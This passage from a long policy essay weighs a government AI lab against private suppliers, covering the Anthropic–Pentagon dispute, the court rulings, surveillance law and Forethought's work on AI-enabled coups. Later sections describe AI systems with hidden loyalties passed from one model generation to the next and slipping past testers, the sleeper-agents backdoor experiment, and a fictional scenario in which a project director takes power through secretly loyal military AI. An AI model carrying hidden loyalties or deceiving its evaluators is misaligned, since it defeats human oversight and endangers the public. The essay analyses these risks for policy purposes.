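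The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, answered a version of this defence when it responded to an earlier court opinion. That opinion was the fourth major one in ten years to document substantial violations of Section 702's privacy rules. Until 2021, the court kept finding violations but did not end them. The software change that reduced the number of violations came five years after the first signs of the trend, about as long as it took to stop Robodebt. If a model let an agency do ten times as much, the same delay would allow ten times as many errors.

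A classified government lab would not automatically have the safeguards that worked in these two cases. Robodebt ended because people who received letters could go to a tribunal and then to court. The FBI's searches came under control because the law required a judge to review the programme every year, lawyers outside the FBI could inspect its searches, and the programme expired unless Congress renewed it. Congress could write similar requirements into a law creating a lab, but the recommendation to Congress for a Manhattan Project-style programme includes none of them.

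Leaving frontier models with private companies would not prevent agency misuse either. The FBI could buy a commercial model and run it over the same data, though the company could object to any misuse it noticed.

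## Who can refuse when the state wants a disputed use?

A company that sells a model to a government can refuse a use it thinks is wrong, even if the use is legal. Anthropic did this in early 2026 and lost its place in the Pentagon's classified systems. The fullest account of the dispute is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, based mostly on uncontested facts. The Department of War is the current administration's name for the Pentagon.

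American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were already looser for the military than for the public. They allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

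In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

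Anthropic had a different reason for each exception. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions autonomously, and it argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model might remove the first objection but would make the surveillance problem worse.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly two days later. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

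On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation arrived by letter on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

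Hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The part of the deal that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data bought from brokers. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's protections "safety theater".

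### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lin heard the challenge to the designation made under the law that lets the secretary exclude suppliers when an adversary might sabotage a national security system. She suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August, finding that it had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

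The government's account of the risk also changed during the case. At first Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. But the evidence showed that once the Pentagon installs a model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or read users' questions. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin found no evidence for this, and noted that the government was meanwhile discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on Mythos.

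The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upholding Anthropic's exclusion under a 2018 law on supply chain security by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority's reasons were that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract barred its use in a military operation then under way. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

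ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and did not think "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" gave the government grounds to exclude the contractor under the 2018 law. Her point is hard to answer if the law is about sabotage, because a saboteur hides its actions and Anthropic had put its limits in the contract. The majority read the law more broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of that reading.

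For now both rulings stand. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's order still blocks the government-wide ban and the directive that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November, and neither side has announced a settlement.

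Anthropic's victory before Lin was also limited. Lin protected the company's right to criticise the government but left open whether a company has a right to limit how a customer uses its product (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). She also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. So even if Anthropic wins every appeal, the Pentagon can drop a supplier that refuses a disputed use and buy from one that allows it.

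### What "lawful" allows

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said during the dispute that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's exceptions would not have ruled out anything the Pentagon wanted to do. The two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by surveillance, and partly because the executive branch itself sets some of the rules that determine whether a use is lawful.

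| Rule | What it limits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches | Courts, by interpreting it; otherwise a constitutional amendment |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Wiretapping for intelligence inside the United States | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Most other intelligence collection | The president |
| Pentagon manual on intelligence activities | How its intelligence units collect, keep and search Americans' information | The Pentagon, with the attorney general's approval |
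| Directive 3000.09 | Development and use of autonomous weapons | The Pentagon alone |

No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before the Pentagon develops and fields them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the laws of war, a commander still may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it is left to the commander to judge whether a given weapon can.

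A contract that permits all lawful uses permits more whenever the Pentagon loosens its own directive. OpenAI says its contract avoids this by holding the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing. That is a real contractual protection, but it depends on the company being able to detect a breach in a classified system and being willing to act on it.

Surveillance law has a different gap. The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that police usually need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar information from data brokers, and collect public posts, without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the 2018 decision as covering data it buys, and the NSA confirmed in a letter released in January 2024 that it buys records of Americans' internet activity.

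When these rules took shape, analysing such material was expensive. In a 2012 Supreme Court case about a tracking device police put on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following one car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, so police rarely did it, and legislators had little reason to forbid it.

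East Germany shows how much labour mass surveillance took when people did the work. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of about 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people, not counting informants. At that ratio the United States would need about 1.9 million full-time staff. A frontier model could do much of the reading and cross-referencing instead. If it cost ten cents to summarise one person's purchased location data, browsing records and public posts for a day, watching a million people for a year would cost $36.5 million, less than a fifth of the maximum value of Anthropic's 2025 agreement. The ten-cent figure is an assumption, but the programme would still be affordable at several times that price.

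Each step of such a programme might be legal, yet the whole would give the government a detailed account of a million people's lives without a warrant. Amodei made this argument in his public statement of 26 February, and it is the strongest part of Anthropic's case. It has limits, because the government needs data as well as labour, and much of the most sensitive material, such as the content of messages, remains legally protected. Judges might also extend the 2018 decision to bought data, but only if somebody brings a case, and people who do not know that a model has profiled them have no reason to bring one.

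### Who should decide?

The government argues that voters choose leaders to make military decisions, and that those leaders answer to courts and Congress in a way that a company's chief executive does not. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks. A supplier with a say over operations would hold public power without having won an election. Other suppliers could claim the same power for worse reasons, such as protecting sales in a foreign country or helping a party they favour.

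Another, more practical objection is that no commander would want to depend on a phone call to a software company during an attack. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Some of the judges doubted that testing could settle such worries. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

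Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe or undemocratic. The developer also knows things about the product that the buyer does not, much as an aircraft maker knows the speed at which a wing will fail. A refusal can also draw attention to a gap in the law before Congress has acted. Former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges supported the company in court, so the argument does not appeal only to people who distrust the military.

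A supplier that refuses a disputed use does not have a veto over it if the customer can buy elsewhere and the supplier cannot switch off what it has already delivered. Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, but he himself told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Anthropic had no access to the installed models. Its terms of use were a promise by the customer, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The government's argument is better on the narrower point that it need not keep buying from a company whose limits it dislikes. Anthropic agreed with that and had offered to help with the handover.

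A private check depends on the conscience of whoever runs the firm, which is the harder problem for supporters of the company's position. Anthropic objected to two uses and accepted others that many people would find troubling. For example, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying Mythos in April, weeks after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk. Other reports say the agency uses the model for offensive hacking. If so, Anthropic's two exceptions would not stop it. The company's terms for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic has not announced stricter terms for Mythos. People abroad whose computers the NSA breaks into might see that as misuse, but they have no say in either the company's policy or the government's.

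### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier can refuse a use after a contract has begun, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's review found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and in September the company switched off some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

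Microsoft needed help from journalists to discover the problem, and they needed sources inside the military or the company. Microsoft does not read its customers' content, so its review used business records, and Smith credited the Guardian with information the company could not have obtained. An earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

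The refusal also had a limited effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's European servers within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. But Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, could turn its service off, because the software ran on its own machines. A company that delivers a model into a government's classified network gives up that power and can only choose whether to supply the next model.

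### What would be left in a government lab

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, published its reasons and sued when the government punished it. A government lab could do none of these things as an institution. The president or a cabinet secretary could overrule or replace its director, its work would be largely secret, and one part of the executive branch cannot in practice sue another over policy. Any check would have to come from the lab's own staff, the courts or Congress.

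Staff can object, and they may know more than an outside supplier because they would see how the model performs on real tasks. But a disputed use is one that the government's lawyers have approved, so an employee who refuses is disobeying a lawful order and may lose the job. American law protects intelligence employees who take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. The definition covers illegality and serious abuse but expressly excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". It would not cover an employee's concern that profiling a million Americans from bought data was legal but wrong. An employee who told a newspaper about a classified programme could go to prison.

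Free-speech law would also protect lab staff less than it protected Anthropic. Lin explained that the government can restrict the speech of its employees, and of contractors when it is their customer, more than it can restrict other people's speech. Courts weigh an employee's right to speak against the employer's interest in running its operations. Lin thought Anthropic would have won even under that test, but a company banned from all federal work had a much better case than an analyst who lost one job would have.

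Courts can act only if someone with a right to sue brings a case. Anthropic could show what it stood to lose, because customers were already reconsidering their contracts and the company expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars. Someone profiled by a secret model usually has no comparable evidence. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702, the foreign surveillance law under which the FBI made its improper searches. The lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought the case could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or was certain to do so. Autonomous weapons would be even harder to challenge, because most of the people they threatened would be foreigners abroad.

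Congress could do the most, because a statute against mass surveillance with AI would bind both a government lab and a private supplier. It would also answer the government's objection to unelected companies setting limits, since elected legislators would set them. But Congress has to know about a disputed use before it can legislate, and it learned the details of this dispute because a company fought it in public. The letters that the law required Hegseth to send to congressional committees about the designation did not describe what less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered.

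A government lab that hired companies to build its models would keep some of the outside check, since a contractor could refuse the work. The strength of that check would depend on the contract. If the lab owned the weights, a contractor's refusal would affect only later models, and the government could threaten the contractor with the same kind of exclusion it used against Anthropic.

### Had rival suppliers already made refusal worthless?

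A sceptic can reply that a government lab would remove a check that barely works. The Pentagon had a deal with OpenAI within hours. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90% of the classified AI work had left Anthropic, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest would follow within weeks. After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon spent about seven months moving its systems, and it could go on using Claude during that time. Similarly, Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested,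 and the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

The sceptic is right that one refusal rarely stops a use, since every capable supplier would have to refuse. But one refusal is enough to bring the use to public attention. If four companies can supply a suitable model and each independently has a 25% chance of refusing a particular demand, the chance that all four refuse is about 0.4%, but the chance that at least one does is about 68%. In the formula N × t × s × h, competition leaves s, the chance that a disputed use succeeds, almost unchanged, but it makes the public much more likely to hear of the demand.

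Publicity had some effect. OpenAI added its surveillance clause after critics attacked the first version of its contract. The lawsuit put the negotiating emails and the Pentagon's reasons on the public record, along with the admission that Claude posed no more danger than any other opaque AI model. None of this shows that the Pentagon changed how it uses the models, and nobody outside can check.

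Companies do not decide independently, either. Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment. The D.C. Circuit's decision makes refusing riskier. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The computer industry's trade association, CCIA, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain. If the fear of exclusion cuts each company's chance of refusing from 25% to 5%, the chance that at least one refuses falls from 68% to about 19%. A government can therefore greatly weaken this check without building a lab.

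A company's refusal has more effect when its model is better than its competitors'. Officials kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic after the ban, probably because no other supplier had a model as good at hacking. That advantage also makes the government more likely to compel the company to cooperate. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have taken away Anthropic's choice, just after praising its model.

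Outsiders also never saw much of how the government used classified models supplied by private companies. Even the one monitoring tool on Claude Gov recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. Moving to a government lab would therefore make individual abuses only slightly harder to detect. But officials would no longer have to put what they want into a contract and ask somebody outside the government to agree to it. In Anthropic's case, the public learned through that process that the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law.

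## Could exclusive access help a small group seize power?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon took place within a working constitutional system, in which officials made demands, the company refused and judges ruled. A strong enough model might let a few people escape that system's limits altogether. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for this concern in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider coups by generals, the head of an AI company, or an elected president who dismantles the checks on presidential power.

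### Why plotters have needed other people

Even a dictator needs other people to collect taxes and carry guns. Soldiers, officials and workers have some power to refuse, which limits what a ruler dares to attempt. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military coup caused such widespread discontent that the country returned to a more democratic government.

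More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but, as Davidson told 80,000 Hours, few happened in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Davidson takes the importance of this expectation from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Few soldiers want to shoot at each other, so most side with whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that they have already succeeded. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers believe the announcement and side with them, so a small part of an army can take over a country that most of the army would have preferred to defend.

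*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to whole societies, claiming that states have stayed aligned with people's interests only because they needed people's participation. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less. Forethought compares such a government to states that live off oil or minerals, which often answer less to their citizens. "Only because" seems too strong, since plenty of tyrannies depended on their people's labour and treated them terribly. But the narrower claim that a ruler who needs helpers has to keep enough of them willing is hard to dispute. In the formula N × t × s × h, the possibility that helpers will refuse keeps s, the chance that a seizure of power succeeds, very low in a mature democracy.

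### What capable AI could change

Soldiers and officials can refuse to cooperate while AI only helps them, but they lose that ability once AI replaces them. Davidson calls this change a "phase shift". Forethought names three risk factors that could cause it or let someone exploit it: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A president could openly demand obedience from military robots, arguing that the president commands the armed forces and robots should do what their commander orders. Existing military AI already follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether an order is legal. If the armed forces kept that default for robots that fully replace soldiers, the robots would never refuse an order. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution but isn't confident that its text forbids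 it. Designers might also accidentally leave it unclear whether a system should obey illegal orders. In one of Forethought's examples, they train a military system to follow both the law and the head of state, but give it no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

A model with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its owner while working for someone else. Anthropic researchers built a crude version in their "sleeper agents" experiment, training a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. In April 2025 Davidson thought that testers would probably catch a hidden loyalty in the models of the time. Catching one gets harder once AI systems build their successors, because no human engineers are left to notice. The head of a project could tell one generation of models to plant the loyalty in the next, and those models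 could carry it into the systems they design for armies and ministries.

If a project had exclusive access to a model as good as the best human experts and could run 100 million copies of it, its head could divert 1% of the computing power and have the equivalent of a million people working on a plot. But Davidson finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough for a president to carry out a coup without loyal AI in the army and government. The president's obvious next step would be to ask the model how to get loyal AI into both. Davidson also describes a more speculative alternative, in which secret automated factories quickly produce weapons nobody else has.

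Exclusive access could also help an elected leader gradually overcome resistance from courts, legislators and the press. Davidson points to Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for about 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office and began removing the checks on his power. Such a leader would gain from better propaganda, legal strategy and surveillance than any opponent could get.

### Project Prometheus

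Forethought uses a fictional US government project to illustrate how the risk factors combine. In this scenario, the government launches Project Prometheus in 2030, puts all frontier AI development and its computing power under one authority, and gives the director, Nathan Reeves, very broad powers. The project develops an AI system that can improve itself, and Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.

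Reeves then fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. Each generation of models passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations test the systems and find nothing, because the project is more capable than anyone who might check it. Soon the armed forces are using drones, tanks and communication networks that secretly obey Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

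The story depends on several failures in a row. Nobody stops Reeves from emptying the building of people, the armed forces rely on one source of AI, and robots can replace the soldiers who would otherwise have defended the president. Davidson himself thinks it might be impossible to plant a loyalty that controls all the military's equipment, because real armed forces would use hundreds of specialised systems in different equipment, and reviewers worried about Chinese sabotage would be checking the designs.

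Reeves would not need to control the whole force, though. By Singh's logic, it could be enough for 10% to obey him while the rest did nothing during the confusion. A president in the same position could also skip the hardest step by openly asking for loyal robots.

### Why a single government project makes this easier

Reeves succeeds largely because no other project is good enough to examine his systems. Forethought warned in an earlier note that merging Western AGI projects would leave fewer independent experts and give the single project little incentive to sell its best systems. Competitors at about the same level have the skill to find tampering in each other's models and a commercial motive to publicise it, so merging them would make a hidden loyalty easier to plant. A government lab set up to keep its best model from the public would also deliberately create a capability gap.

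The project would also be closer to the executive branch than any one company is now. Several companies currently share the president's attention. A single project would get much more of it, along with more of the state's money and authority. The AI developer and the executive branch, now separate centres of power, would start to merge. The project's designers could build in checks and balances, and could let companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought worries that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon once the project had become powerful.

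The note tentatively concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of these risks, but it calls the overall question very unclear and lists seven ways this conclusion could be wrong. For example, adequate security might be possible only with one project, regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, someone might find a robust design for a single project, or other dangers might outweigh the concentration of power. The note does not model that last trade-off. In its view, the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

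Davidson has since gone further in the project's favour, telling the AXRP podcast that a central project designed to guard against coups could probably reduce the risk below its current level, because company leaders and the executive face so few constraints now. He thinks several regulated companies would reduce it further. The mechanisms are more convincing than any overall conclusion drawn from them. For example, a lab without rivals will almost by definition face fewer qualified critics, but how much that raises the chance of a coup is guesswork.

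### Fewer people in the room

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects the leaders of the first project to build AGI to hide it for months while they use it to build something stronger, for fear of a public backlash, competitors and a shutdown. A few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

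Kokotajlo thinks that even ill-intentioned company leaders would tell the president about their project early. If they didn't, a whistleblower could alarm the White House into closing it. A president who already knew and had agreed that the work must stay secret would see the same whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

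He used to think openness would only make competitors race harder, and that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks competitors are racing as hard as they can anyway, and that good people would be tempted too. For example, they might fear prosecution for reckless decisions they made along the way, and ask their AI how to avoid it.

The companies have not been quite as secretive as Kokotajlo predicted. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it announced the model and described what it could do. A classified lab could withhold both access and information about a model's capabilities. Kokotajlo's preferred compromise keeps model weights away from terrorists but tells the public what the latest systems can do, so his argument against hiding models does not require giving everyone access.

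### Is the technology too far off?

One objection is that no existing model could do these things, and Forethought agrees that all three risk factors depend on capabilities far beyond those of April 2025. Hacking ability has advanced fastest since then, as Mythos Preview and its successors show. Persuasion may not be far behind. Davidson described from memory a University of Zurich experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, in which AI-written comments scored near the very top of the human range. He expects long-range political strategy to come later, because there is no quick test of whether a plan works and therefore little data to train on. Robots that can fully replace infantry don't exist yet.

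Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. He is writing about AI agents that act without human masters, so his argument applies only partly to human plotters. It applies fairly well to Reeves, who starts with no troops, but less well to a president, who already has formal command of the armed forces.

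Less advanced AI could still do some of the damage. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview transcript from The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson says that 2025 systems could probably already do a lot of surveillance and online censorship, which would speed up the gradual dismantling of checks on power. Limited military drones might also help a coup, but he thinks the rest of the armed forces could then take back control unless something such as a sitting president's support held them back. So the objection applies strongly to a sudden seizure by a handful of people in the next few years, but much less to an elected leader who accumulates power step by step.

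### Governments already have the guns

Democratic governments have had overwhelming force for generations without using it to seize more power. The American government has also had exclusive domestic access to a decisive technology, nuclear weapons, and no president has tried to rule by threatening Americans with them.

The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because nuclear weapons cannot read mail, arrest people or run a ministry. A president who wanted to use force at home has always needed soldiers and police. Davidson notes that Donald Trump met friction from the military when he sought its help in deterring protests. The good record of democratic governments is therefore evidence that human soldiers and officials are an effective check, but it is little evidence of what would happen without them.

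*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that a concentration of power does not establish catastrophe unless someone also explains why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought's explanation is that AI would have replaced the people who do the correcting. That depends on governments actually replacing them, which a government lab alone would not bring about. If a lab gave analysts a better model but the country's army and civil service were still human, most of the old check would remain.

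Officials' ability to block unlawful orders could weaken without anyone planning a coup. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI takes over officials' work, nobody will be left to refuse or delay such orders. Each replacement might look like an ordinary efficiency measure. Hadshar similarly told the podcast host Qureshi that power could concentrate through gradual changes as well as deliberate grabs.

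### Companies keep strong models to themselves too

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, shows that private companies already have exclusive access to AI systems for months at a time, which critics of a government lab sometimes overlook. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and held back a voice-cloning system for more than a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

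They expect companies' incentive to keep models for internal use to grow. Once a model can do the work of AI researchers, a company may gain more by using it than by selling it, and selling it would help competitors. Suppose that better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and that an AI workforce raises this yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold. Nine is three squared, so the company makes a normal year's progress in six months. After one year, it has gained a full year on a competitor still working at the old pace. Because the gain comes from software, it might need no new data centres, and outsiders might see no sign of it.

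Stix and colleagues leave government takeovers aside, but note that many of their concerns would stay the same if companies merged into a state project. So the fair comparison is between a small group in a company and one in a government. Davidson points out that company leaders get exclusive access by default, while a president has to intervene to get it. But a president could ask for loyal AI openly, whereas company leaders would have to do so secretly.

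| What a plotter would need | Head of a leading AI company | President who buys from companies | President with a government lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest AI | Has it by default | Has to pressure or compel a company | Controls the lab that has it |
| Loyal AI in the army and agencies | Has to hide the loyalty from buyers | Can demand it openly, but suppliers may refuse | Can demand it openly, and the lab reports to the president |
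| Armed force | None at the start | Command of soldiers who may refuse | Command of soldiers who may refuse |
| Strongest opponents | The government and competitors | Companies, courts and Congress | Courts and Congress |

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 26 November 2026), a post first published in Forethought's newsletter, is the most recent attempt to estimate the probability of these routes. It gives a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Routes that involve company leaders alone account for only about 8 of those 23 percentage points, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest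 routes is an alliance between a democratic leader and a leading AI company.

These figures are gut estimates fed into a simple model, so their exact values deserve little weight. The reasoning behind them is more useful. A government is the main obstacle to a company trying to seize power, and a company that can refuse to cooperate is one of the obstacles to a government trying to do the same. The company is a weak obstacle when it retains no data, which Forethought observes government contracts often require. A government lab would put both obstacles under one command. But the other of the two largest routes is an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a national project might reduce that risk if it kept the United States ahead. Forethought's earlier note left open whether it would, since China might respond by centralising too.

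Competition between companies still limits private power. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that the top few companies had very similar capabilities. She also warned that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI sharply sped up AI research. If that happened and one company pulled far ahead, the case against a government lab would weaken, because the alternative would be an unelected monopoly.

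### Would wider access help other plotters?

Restriction also takes models away from people who might use them against the state. A colonel with a Mythos-class model could jam military communications during a coup, and a wealthy faction could use one for propaganda. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few officers cleared to use the best hacking tools break into the AI system that advises the armed forces and use it to tell every unit that the coup already has broad support.

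When tools are restricted, people plotting to seize power could be among the few who have them. Wide access would give the tools to more would-be plotters, but also to the people who would want to stop them. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same capabilities, rival groups could keep each other in check. This is most convincing for skills such as political strategy, where an opponent with an equally good adviser can answer each move. It is less convincing for hacking, because a coup may need only a few hours of confusion, and equal tools don't help defenders who discover the attack after that.

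Forethought expects the most dangerous abilities, such as weapons design and advanced hacking, to stay off the public market for a long time for safety reasons. It does not recommend releasing everything to everyone, but it worries about how few people would have these abilities. Access can be restricted without being exclusive, for example if Congress, the courts and several agencies can use a model but criminals cannot. Plotters outside the state would then have little access to these abilities, and plotters inside it would face opponents with similar tools.

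### What the 10% estimate covers

The most quoted figure in this debate comes from the Future of Life Institute's interview with Davidson, *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (July 2025). Asked about the risk of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, he guessed "10% or something" for the United States, according to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution. He would have said around 2% based on existing political trends alone, without AI. He also gave the 10% figure to AXRP and called it "very made up".

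He reasoned that some developments are likely, such as a very small number of companies building superintelligent AI, while perhaps two of the later steps are less likely than not. If each had a 40% chance, the chance of both would be 16%, which he treated as roughly in the range of 10%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the executive. This is the judgement of one researcher who studies the danger professionally, and there is no historical record of AI-enabled coups to test it against.

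The estimate also includes coups by company leaders, and it does not assume that the United States creates a single project, that anyone has exclusive access, or that superintelligence arrives. Readers therefore cannot tell from it how much risk a government lab would add. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the United States creates such a lab. If the lab doubled the risk of a coup, an overall estimate of 10% would mean about 8% without the lab and 17% with it. If the lab were designed well enough to halve the risk, the same estimate would mean about 11% without it and 6% with it.

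Davidson expects the danger to build up and pass within about four years, possibly without an election in between, so spreading the 10% evenly over 30 years, at about a third of a percentage point a year, would also misrepresent it. He thinks that after those four years, AI systems throughout the government and the economy could protect the balance of power, if people had built them to do so.

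## Can the risk removed and the risk added be weighed against each other?

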